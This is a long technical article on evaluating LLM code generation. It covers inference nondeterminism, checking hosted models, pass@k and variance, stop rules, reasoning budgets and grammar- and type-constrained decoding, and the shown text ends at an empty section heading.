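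The resulting errors are tiny, and they change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In the `largest` example, `0` leads `nums` by 0.4 in logits, so rounding will probably never change that choice. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where the top two tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Once rounding changes one token, the model continues from a different prefix, and most of the later tokens change too. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, the outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nowhere after the first difference.

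Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made the problem widely known with *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post about the experiment, all 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 another. The company argued that the variation comes from changes in the batch, not from parallel GPU threads finishing in a random order, which is the usual explanation. Most kernels return the same result every time for an input of the same shape.

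Two small experiments fit this account. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in batches of different sizes. The output matched the single run in batches of 32 and 128 but diverged at token 58 in a batch of 8. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), greedy decoding produced the same 164 programs, byte for byte, when repeated on the same machine. An evaluator with a private machine and a fixed batch size may never encounter this problem.

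How much hardware and batch size affect scores depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all with greedy decoding. On the easy part of LiveCodeBench in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 1.7 and 2.3 points for two reasoning models, and 0.8 and 1.0 for two non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write far more tokens, so there are more points where the top two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), the standard deviation was below 0.4 points for all four models.

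### Exact inference and its price

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% in the first version and about 34% after SGLang's developers built the kernels into their engine. The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues measured a drop from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of eleven requests required deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. Their system generates at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed size, and rolls back if the results differ.

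vLLM offers a batch-invariant mode too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it as beta in late 2026. Setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` switches it on, and the list of tested models includes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked how far such modes keep their promise. They computed the logits for the same text in two different ways and counted the pairs that matched in every bit. "Generated or reread" compares logits from token-by-token generation with logits from reading the finished text in one pass.

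| Engine and mode | Model | Batch size | Prompt in chunks | Generated or reread | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FlashAttention 3) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FlashAttention 3) | Gemma 3 4B | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |

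Gemma 3's poor result is a reason to check vLLM's list of tested models, which does not include it. The SGLang row matters more here because an evaluator who rolls back by resending a shortened program makes the model reprocess tokens that it first generated one at a time, and the new logits almost never match the original ones exactly. Most mismatches are too small to change a token, but some resumed programs may differ from the original only because of them. A simple control is to cut programs at the same points, resume them unchanged, and count how many come out differently.

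Higher precision also helps. FP32 roughly doubles memory and running time, so Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged. Different GPUs still add numbers in different orders under LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order, and got bit-identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPU for the linear layers, which do most of the computation. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

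Exact replay is worth the trouble for debugging and for experiments that change one token and compare what follows. It is less useful for estimating how often a model writes correct code, because a repeatable greedy run is still a single run, and where two tokens were nearly tied, the model could easily have picked the other one. For these estimates, Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars if there is enough compute, and FP32 for anyone who reports just one greedy run.

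### When a host runs the model

A host makes all of these decisions for its customers and usually doesn't publish them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers, and points to chat templates, serving software and *quantization* (storing weights in fewer bits).

The same model can score very differently on different hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times through each of about a dozen hosts. Several hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and the lowest scored 36.7%. Microsoft explained that its servers had used an older version of vLLM, which ignored the request for high reasoning effort. If a customer had compared two decoding methods by running each on a different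 one of these hosts, the difference in scores would have come mostly from the hosts.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a tool for such checks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, gives reference scores from Moonshot's own API and the settings used to produce them. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, for example, the reference score is 98.4%, averaged over 32 runs at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. A user can run the same test on a host and compare the scores. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an earlier version that focused on tool calls, where a badly configured host can break a coding agent even if the model's prose looks normal. Some suppliers now use the tool themselves. NVIDIA, for instance, reports that it evaluated Kimi K2.5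 with it.

For models without such a tool, the evaluator can run a trusted copy of the weights and compare its outputs with the host's. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, points out that exact matching works only if both sides use the same device and software, which is seldom the case. A statistical test doesn't require identical outputs. The evaluator samples many answers to the same prompts from both sources and computes a distance between the two sets of texts. The evaluator then pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and computes the distance for each split. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the host is probably serving something different. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed a test of this kind and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Such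 a test can detect a difference but can't show whether the host's version is worse.

A host that passes may later change its software. Pape and colleagues advise recording the date, the exact model identifier and any system fingerprint returned with the response, and repeating important evaluations. If a router sends requests to several hosts, the log should also record which host handled each one.

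### Compiling, passing and running out of time

The *compile rate* is the share of programs that a parser or compiler accepts. It is easy to measure, but also easy to overrate because many programs that compile still fail their tests. In the rollback study by Wu and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B with ordinary decoding wrote HumanEval programs that compiled 84% of the time and passed the tests 23% of the time. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Biagiola and colleagues added type constraints to CodeLlama-34B at temperature 0.1, the compile rate rose from 92.6% to 94.9%, while the share of programs that passed fell from 50.3% to 46.5%.

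Functional correctness is the better measure, though a program can return the right answer using the wrong method. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, asked for programs that simulate electricity grids and checked each program's numerical result. They then reviewed the programs that had returned the right number. Among these, only 66% of the programs produced by plain repair with error messages had done the analysis the user requested, compared with 88% of those produced by the method they propose.

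A program that never finishes should count as a failure. The evaluator may be tempted to leave it out, since nobody knows whether it would have passed, but this favours whichever method runs out of time more often. At temperature 1, Gemma-2-2B with type constraints passed 26.6% of the HumanEval tasks in the experiments of Biagiola and colleagues, and 28.5% without them. The constrained runs hit the time or token limit on 9.5% of tasks, and the unconstrained runs almost never did. If the study had dropped those tasks, the constrained score would have been 26.6 / 0.905 = 29.4%, and the worse method would have looked better. (A limit that is too short for the task is another matter, and the next section deals with it.)

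The tests also have time limits, so whether a program passes can depend on the machine. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to the public judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Of the runs they analysed, 7.3% exceeded the time limit, and they warn that identical code can get different verdicts on different submissions. On a private machine, the evaluator can avoid most of this variation by running tests on an otherwise idle processor and repeating those that end close to the limit.

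Methods that use test results during generation need two sets of tests, one visible to the method and one hidden. Suppose the visible test for `largest` is the list [3, 1, 2]. The version that starts from 0 passes it, so a method that retries until the visible test passes will return this buggy version. A hidden test with [-3, -1] exposes the bug. If the method could also see the hidden test, its score would no longer measure how it performs when the user has written only a few tests, as is usual. In the rollback study, Wu and colleagues ran the hidden tests only after generation had ended and did not use the results to choose a program.

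### One success in k tries, or k successes in a row

The usual score for sampled programs is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all tests. The evaluator generates n programs per task, with n at least k, and counts the number c that pass. Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased estimate for one task:

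$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. If 5 of 20 programs pass and k is 5, the formula gives 0.81. The more obvious calculation, $1 - (1 - 5/20)^5$, gives 0.76 and is too low on average.

Pass@k suits a user who can recognize the correct program among several, for instance by running good tests. Someone who lets the generator work unattended needs *pass^k*, the chance that all k programs pass:

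$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The chance of passing every run falls quickly as the number of runs grows. A generator that is right 90% of the time passes eight independent runs with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. If the 90% is an estimate from 18 successes in 20 programs, the unbiased formula gives a lower figure, 0.35, because raising a noisy estimate to the eighth power overstates the result on average.

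The evaluator must compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. A model with a 90% chance of solving each task on any given run has a pass^8 of 43%. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real models are often closer to the second pattern. Across the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, an average of about 80% of problems either passed in all five runs or failed in all five.

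### How far chance can move a score

If a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 164} = 0.039$, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points either way, which is larger than many reported improvements.

Running each problem several times helps less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues divide the variance of a score into two parts, for N problems with R runs each:

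$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in difficulty between problems and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of one problem. More runs per problem shrink only the $\mu_w$ term. On their 99 recent LeetCode problems, $\sigma_b^2$ made up about 74% of the total variance for the median model. If the proportion were the same on HumanEval and the model scored 50%, ten runs per problem would reduce the margin from 7.7 to 6.7 points. An evaluator who treated the 1,640 programs as independent would report a margin of 2.4 points, which is far too small for a claim about new problems.

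That margin is also too large for a claim about these 164 problems alone. For such a claim the difficulty of the problems is fixed, so only the variance between runs counts, and the margin would be about 1.2 points. Evaluators should state which claim they are making. Under the stricter reading, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. They sampled at temperature 0.3, and repeated runs would probably help more at higher temperatures, where programs vary more.

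Comparing two methods on the same problems is easier than estimating either score, because hard problems are hard for both. Suppose method A solves 82 of the 164 problems and method B solves 92. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 11 points. A *paired test* uses only the problems on which the methods disagree. If B solves 14 that A misses and A solves 4 that B misses, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If those counts are 40 and 30 instead, the totals are still 82 and 92, but the probability rises to about 28%. The evaluator therefore needs each method's result on every problem, and should publish these results so that others can run the same test.

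With sampling, each method also needs several seeds. Biagiola and colleagues ran every setting on HumanEval ten times and used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The coding scores in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* are averages of ten independent runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances, then using the rest of the budget for more problems.

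### Giving every method the same budget

A method that retries has more chances to succeed than one that writes a single program, so a comparison between them mostly measures the extra chances. Wu, Wang and Fan report gains of 32 to 56 points on their grid tasks, but they compare results after up to three rounds of repair, with added documentation, against an unassisted first attempt. This comparison is useful for judging the whole system, but it does not show that the repairs work better than three fresh attempts would.

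An *equal-budget comparison* gives every method the same number of tokens, including those it throws away. In the rollback study, each method had 1,536 tokens per task, and the baseline restarted from the prompt. Restarting is the right kind of baseline, but a restart must be able to produce a different program. Greedy decoding always starts `largest` from 0, so ten greedy restarts give ten copies of the same bug, apart from the rare numerical flip.

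Wu and colleagues' main experiments used temperature 0 for both restarts and rollback, but only rollback had the penalty on failed branches, which made the comparison less fair. For CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, restarts solved 23% of tasks, the same as ordinary decoding without restarts. Rollback still did better in a separate, fairer comparison at temperature 0.2.

Even a temperature of 0.2 produces little variation between restarts. With the logits in the `largest` example, the model picks `0` with probability 0.88 at that temperature, so four attempts all contain the bug 60% of the time. At temperature 1, this happens only 7% of the time. Both figures assume that the rest of each program is correct and that every other starting value works. On many tasks, a high temperature also adds errors elsewhere, so the best value can't be known in advance. The evaluator should choose it on separate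 tasks, as carefully as the settings of the new method.

Methods that use the same number of tokens can use different amounts of compute. Some of the uncertainty measures in the rollback study need five extra passes through the model for every token, and the study reports that it did not adjust for this. Rollback also runs the visible tests after each new line, while a restart runs them once per program. If tests are slow, running time or cost is the fairer budget. It is best to report the score at several budgets, because a method that beats restarts at 1,500 tokens may lose to them at 15,000, which allows more attempts.

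### Problems the model has already seen

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its problems or solutions were in the model's training data. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a recent model may well have been trained on its solutions. Comparing two decoding methods on the same model removes only part of this problem, by ensuring that both methods have the same memorized solutions available. When a model has memorized a solution, it generates each token with near certainty, so rollback or any other control has little to correct. The measured benefit may then be smaller than it would be on new problems.

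Evaluators usually use newer problems to reduce the risk that a model saw them in training. Wu and colleagues included 90 recent competition problems for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues took the most recent that LeetCode offered in March 2026. Both say this reduces the risk but does not remove it, since a new problem may closely resemble an old one. Open weights make the check easier because weights downloaded in March cannot have been trained on a problem written in April. With a fixed revision, the evaluator can compare scores on problems from before and after the model's release. If difficulty is held steady, a sharp drop at that date suggests that the model had memorised the earlier problems.

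## Setting the rule for when generation stops

A badly chosen stop rule can make a correct program fail. The evaluator can stop generation at a stop string, a token limit or the *end token*, which the model writes to mark the end of its text. The evaluator can also use a parser to stop generation when the function is complete, or an external check, usually a set of tests, to stop it when the program works.

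A complete function is harder to detect in some languages than in others. In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) detect one in Java by waiting for the brace that closes it. Python has no closing mark, and another indented line could always follow a line such as `return best`, so the parser has to wait for the first unindented line and then discard it.

### How a correct program fails

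Suppose the model answers the request for `largest` with a correct program in two parts, followed by a remark:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]

    for n in nums:
        best = bigger(best, n)
    return best

def bigger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b

This also works for negative numbers.
```

Four of the five stop rules below turn this answer into a failure.

| Stop rule | Last text kept | Stop reason in the log | Result |
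|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | `best = nums[0]` | Stop string | Returns `None` |
| `def` at the start of a line | `return best` | Stop string | `NameError`: `bigger` is not defined |
| Token limit, slightly too low | `return a if a >` | Length | `SyntaxError` |
| End token only | The closing remark | End token | `SyntaxError` |
| Parser that waits for every function `largest` calls | `return a if a > b else b` | Parser | Passes |

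Truncation by the length limit is easy to find in the logs, because the stop reason and a syntax error in the last line both point to it. Truncation at a blank line looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, because the program is valid Python and the log shows a normal stop. To find these cases, the evaluator can rerun the failed tasks with greedy decoding, a generous length limit and no stop strings. If a failed program is the beginning of one that passes, the stop rule caused the failure.

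A stop string that suits one model can ruin another's score. If the prompt ends with a function's signature, a model that continues directly from it writes only the body, and a new `def` is a reasonable sign that the body is over. A chat model often writes an introductory sentence and then repeats the signature. Stopping at `def` would end its output before the function begins, leaving no code to test.

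Stopping too late is safer than stopping too early, because a script can later remove the remark in the example and keep the two functions, but it can't restore a missing `return best`. A late stop does use extra computation to generate the unwanted text.

### Surplus tokens and how to avoid them

In *When to Stop?*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave five open-weight code models 100 tasks in each of four programming languages. Three programmers marked where the needed code ended in each of the 2,000 outputs. Depending on the model and language, 59% to 100% of the outputs went on past that point with more functions, test code or repeated comments. On the Python tasks, CodeLlama-7B ran to the 300-token limit every time, although the needed code averaged 51 tokens. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on whole files, where one function usually follows another. CodeLlama-34B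 ran to the limit on 82% of the Python tasks, compared with 4% for Phind-CodeLlama, a version of it trained further on programming problems and their solutions.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, CodeFast, adds a small classifier that uses the model's internal state after each token to predict whether the needed code is complete. At each line break, generation ends if most of the predictions on that line were to stop. This made generation 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast on the four main benchmarks, and pass@1 fell by at most 0.2 points. When they let a single prediction end generation instead, it sometimes stopped in the middle of a name, and StarCoder's pass@1 on Python fell from 42.6% to 39.2%. The speedups depend on the token limit, since a higher limit lets the baseline generate more unneeded code. They would also be smaller against a baseline with a good stop string, though Guo and colleagues point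 out that a string such as `def` at the start of a line works only for Python.

Solovyeva and Castor use tests instead of a classifier to decide when to stop. After each line of Python, their program checks for a complete function. If it finds one, it compiles the function, runs the tests and ends generation if they all pass. The method needs no training and runs as a `StoppingCriteria` in Hugging Face's library. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it cut the average HumanEval output of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 983 to 397 tokens and the GPU's energy use by 58%, while pass@1 stayed at 65%. Energy use fell in 29 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and no change in accuracy was statistically significant.

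The method saves nothing when the model fails to solve the task, because generation then runs to its usual end and the checks add work. The ten models solved between 1% and 20% of tasks on a Java version of APPS, a harder benchmark, and eight of them used more energy with the method than without it. Concise models also gain little. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote only 2% fewer tokens on HumanEval and took 21% longer.

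Solovyeva and Castor used the same tests to stop generation and to score the programs. In an evaluation of correctness, the stop rule should use only the visible tests. If these are weak, generation may end at a faulty version, even if the model would have gone on to correct it.

### Running out of tokens while reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the token limit before it writes any code. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, ran seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks, using greedy decoding and a limit of 32k tokens. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts ended without an answer. An evaluator can identify this failure in the logs by checking that the output reached the limit and lacks the marker that closes the reasoning. In 94% of these attempts, the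 model had fallen into a loop, which Twist and colleagues define as a passage that repeats at least three times and fills at least 2,000 characters. They looked for loops only in finished outputs, but an evaluator could run the same check during generation and intervene early.

Greedy decoding may encourage loops, but sampled generations can also run very long. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) sampled from Qwen3.5-4B at temperature 1 on LiveCodeBench, and 45% of the attempts were still unfinished after 64k tokens. Much of this reasoning was probably unnecessary. After further training with answers capped at 8k tokens, the model averaged 8.3k tokens instead of 38.3k, and its score with a 64k limit was only 1 point lower.

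The token limit can matter more than the decoding method under test. The original Qwen3.5-4B solved 5% of the tasks with a limit of 5,120 tokens and 44% with 66,560. Unfinished attempts still count as failures, but when there are many, the score reflects the limit more than the model's programming ability. The evaluator should raise the limit until the score levels off or, if the budget is fixed, report the share of unfinished attempts with the score.

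### Forcing the reasoning to end or continue

*Budget forcing*, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, directly controls the length of the reasoning. To end the reasoning, the software adds the closing marker to the prefix, sometimes with a cue such as "Final Answer:", and the model answers from its reasoning so far. To prolong it, the software blocks the closing marker and adds the word "Wait". *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) controls length during generation with a small logit-level program that counts the reasoning tokens, raises the score of the closing marker at about 95% of the budget, and forces the marker when the budget runs out.

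Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science with a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 worked examples. Prolonging the reasoning raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model kept to it in only 40% of the test runs.

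Later work gives more support for ending the reasoning than for prolonging it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the relation between length and accuracy in *s1* mainly to the runs that were cut short. It also reports that the score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation increased the average reasoning length from about 17k to 25k tokens, while accuracy steadily declined.

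Zavidnyi and colleagues compared ending a model's reasoning at a set limit with ordinary decoding on code tasks, giving both the same total token limit. When Qwen3.5-4B ran out of reasoning tokens on a LiveCodeBench task, they ended its reasoning, added a cue for the answer and allowed 1,024 more tokens for the program.

| Total token limit | Solved, ordinary decoding | Solved, forced answer |
|---|---|---|
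| 5,120 | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| 9,216 | 19.6% | 29.5% |
| 17,408 | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| 33,792 | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| 66,560 | 44.4% | 54.3% |

Forcing an answer helped at every limit and used no more tokens on average. This result comes from one small model that often fails to finish, so the gain should be smaller for a model that usually stops in time. Twist and colleagues also found that forced answers could raise scores and save tokens in the models most prone to overflow, while prompts that asked for shorter reasoning worked for only some models. Switching reasoning off was also competitive for the overflow-prone models, but stronger models needed reasoning for hard algorithmic tasks.

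The token limit for the answer needs to leave room for a whole program, and even `largest` takes several dozen tokens. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) allowed ten tokens after the forced end of reasoning, which is enough for the answer to a mathematics problem. It left budget forcing out of its coding tests because that limit could cut off the code.

### Stopping an attempt because of its confidence

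The evaluator can also use logprobs to decide when to stop. DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Think with Confidence*, generates many attempts at one problem, abandons the doubtful ones early and takes a vote among the rest. It measures confidence at position $i$ from the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

A high value means the model was confident, because the runners-up have very low probabilities. With k = 2 and the probabilities used earlier for `largest`, confidence is 2.31 after `for n` and 0.88 after `best =`.

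DeepConf averages this value over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each problem, it first completes 16 attempts and records the lowest window average in each. The stricter version sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these attempts reach, and ends any later attempt whose window average falls below it. Each attempt's vote for its answer is weighted by confidence, and sampling stops when one answer has 95% of the vote or after 512 attempts.

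On four mathematics competitions with three open-weight models, the stricter version of DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote over 512 attempts. Accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points and often rose. Part of the saving was unrelated to confidence, because DeepConf could stop sampling once the vote was clear, while the baseline always used all 512 attempts.

Fu and colleagues did not test code, and the vote is harder to apply there because two correct versions of `largest` may share few lines, whereas two correct answers to a mathematics problem are the same number. An evaluator could group programs by their outputs on a set of inputs and vote on the groups. If the visible tests are good, however, it is simpler to stop at the first program that passes them, which may happen before the 16 warm-up attempts are complete.

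A related method, DEER, did badly on code. It ends the reasoning when the model seems confident enough in a trial answer, whereas DeepConf abandons low-confidence attempts. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) compared DEER with ordinary decoding, using 16 samples per problem.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, ordinary | LiveCodeBench, DEER | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, DEER |
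|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.2% | 17.4% | 89.7% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 42.1% | 31.3% | 93.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8% | 25.8% | 93.3% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 51.1% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

Nemotron used 85% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench but lost more than half of its correct programs. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it lost only 2.7 points. One likely reason is that methods of this kind average confidence over the whole trial answer, and most tokens in a program are nearly certain. If `largest` has 40 tokens, and the model gives the wrong `0` a probability of 0.51 and every other token 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.97. The one doubtful choice barely lowers the average, so the reasoning ends before the model can reconsider it.

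### What a closed API allows instead

A customer of a closed API can set a token limit, choose an effort level, or close the connection while the answer is arriving. Closing the connection is enough for Solovyeva and Castor's test-based method, which needs only the visible text. The customer can run the tests after each line and disconnect when they pass. But this does not shorten the hidden reasoning, because the model finishes it before the answer starts.

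Customers of closed APIs cannot stop the reasoning and have the model write the code from that point. The token limit generally covers hidden reasoning as well as the answer, so if it is too low, customers pay for the reasoning and may receive no program. A second request at lower effort starts the work again, whereas budget forcing continues from the existing reasoning. Lower effort makes long reasoning less likely but doesn't set an exact length. Through OpenAI's mid-turn steering, a developer could ask GPT-6 to write the code at once, but the model may not comply immediately. Customers also cannot use DeepConf, because it needs logprobs from the reasoning itself.

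### A checklist for stop rules

- Use the end token and a generous limit as the default, and extract the program afterwards. Add a stop string only if it saves substantial computation.
- Try the rule on known correct programs that contain blank lines, helper functions and introductory text. It should keep all the code they need.
- Give every method in a comparison the same stop rule, and count reasoning tokens towards the shared budget.
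- Besides the stop reason, log the number of tokens, the last line kept and whether the reasoning ended.
- Report the share of attempts that reached the limit. If it is high, repeat the test with a higher limit or with forced answers, and report those scores separately.
- Rerun a sample of failed tasks without stop strings and with a higher limit, and count how many of the failed programs were cut-off versions of correct ones.
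- If tests or confidence can end generation, measure accuracy on hidden tests with the rule on and off.

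## Restricting the next token with grammars and type checkers

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, any token that would break a given rule, so mismatched brackets and undeclared variables never enter the program. The rule can come from a grammar, a type system or the documentation of a web service. Whether the rule improves the code depends mostly on how well it fits the programs the model tends to write.

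### From a grammar to a mask

Suppose the model has written `best = nums[0` and gives the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Can the text still become valid Python? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `]` | 0.70 | Yes | 0.82 |
| `)` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `]` with a line break | 0.10 | Yes | 0.12 |
| `:` | 0.05 | Yes, as a slice | 0.06 |

The constrainer uses an *incremental parser*, which reads the prefix and keeps track of what is still open, here one square bracket. For each token in the vocabulary, it checks whether the prefix plus that token could still grow into a valid program. Nothing can rescue `nums[0)`, so the constrainer sets the logit of `)` to minus infinity. The softmax then shares out the probability among the allowed tokens. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token $v$ in $A$ is

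$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in A} p(u)$$

Here $Z$ is 0.85. The loop picks a token using $q$, the parser reads it, and the next step begins. The constrainer allows the end token only when the text is a complete program.

The constrainer must accept every beginning of a valid program and nothing else. An ordinary parser can't do this because it would reject `best = nums[0` as unfinished. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method works with greedy decoding, top-k sampling or any other way of picking a token, but needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Customers of closed APIs don't get these probabilities, so they depend on constrainers that the vendor runs, such as the one behind OpenAI's custom tools.

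Tokens rarely line up with the units of a grammar. A single token containing `]` followed by a line break closes a bracket and ends the statement, so the parser has to take two steps to check it. In JSON, the single token `","` can close one string, add a comma and open the next string. A token can also cover only part of a unit. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator, `bvand`, that the model writes in pieces, starting with `b` and `v`. The parser cannot advance until the operator is complete. Engines therefore also run a *lexer*, which works character by character. After `bv`, it has narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

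### What the mask costs

Checking 128,000 tokens one by one at every step would be far too slow. In *LLGuidance*, Moskal, Nori and colleagues describe their open-source engine, which avoids this by storing the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. Suppose the grammar requires a whole number and the vocabulary has twelve tokens. When the engine finds that `a` is not allowed, it also skips `ab`, `an`, `and` and `ant`, and six checks are enough for all twelve tokens. The lexer handles nearly all checks, and the slower parser is involved in at most 1% of them.

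On a benchmark of JSON schemas, the engine computed a mask in about 50 microseconds on average. A model typically takes far longer to produce a token, and the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model, so masking may add no delay. About 0.5% of masks were slower, however, taking 1.6 milliseconds each. Moskal and colleagues say they have not tested grammars other than JSON extensively, so an evaluator who constrains a programming language should measure the speed again.

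XGrammar, a rival engine, does more of the work in advance. For each state of the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always allowed, tokens that are never allowed, and tokens, such as a closing bracket, whose validity depends on the context. Only the last group needs checking during generation. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that this preparation took more than a second for the tool-calling formats they tested. Their new version of the engine cut it to about 10 milliseconds, and generation took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

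Each team reports that the other's engine is slow. Li and colleagues measured LLGuidance at 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token. Moskal and colleagues report that XGrammar's preparation can take minutes and that some of its masks take hundreds of milliseconds. The teams used different grammars and each was testing a rival, so neither result is a reliable guide to speed on a third grammar. Outputs need checking as well as speed. When Li and colleagues ran LLGuidance inside SGLang, Qwen3-0.6B returned empty outputs and Llama 3.1 8B drifted from English into other languages.

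### Adding a type checker

Even a perfect grammar catches few of the errors that stop a program from compiling. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that syntax accounted for 6% of compile errors in TypeScript written by open-weight models. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs a string.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has just written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. CodeLlama-34B would have continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but wrong, because `parseInt` requires a string. The type constrainer searches a graph, with types as nodes and operations as edges, for a way to get from a number to a string, and finds that calling `.toString()` on a number gives one. It therefore blocks `, 10)` but allows `.toString()`, which the model then generated.

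Such a search could continue forever, since an expression can always grow longer. The constrainer therefore ignores very complex types. It also covers only part of TypeScript. For example, it does not support imports, user-defined classes, or calls to functions defined later in the program.

Checking types takes much longer than checking a grammar. When Mündler and colleagues computed full masks, every task ran past a five-minute limit. They switched to *sample-and-check*, which draws a token, checks only that one, and draws again if the check fails. This gives each allowed token the same probability as a mask would. With Gemma-2-2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median task took 39% longer than ordinary decoding on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks.

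Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Type constraints removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, while a perfect grammar would have removed 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average. Some gains came from correcting simple slips. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote a function with a `return` inside a loop but none after it, so the function would have returned nothing for some inputs. The constrainer did not let the function end there, and the model added `return 1`, which was correct.

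### Two tests of the same constrainer

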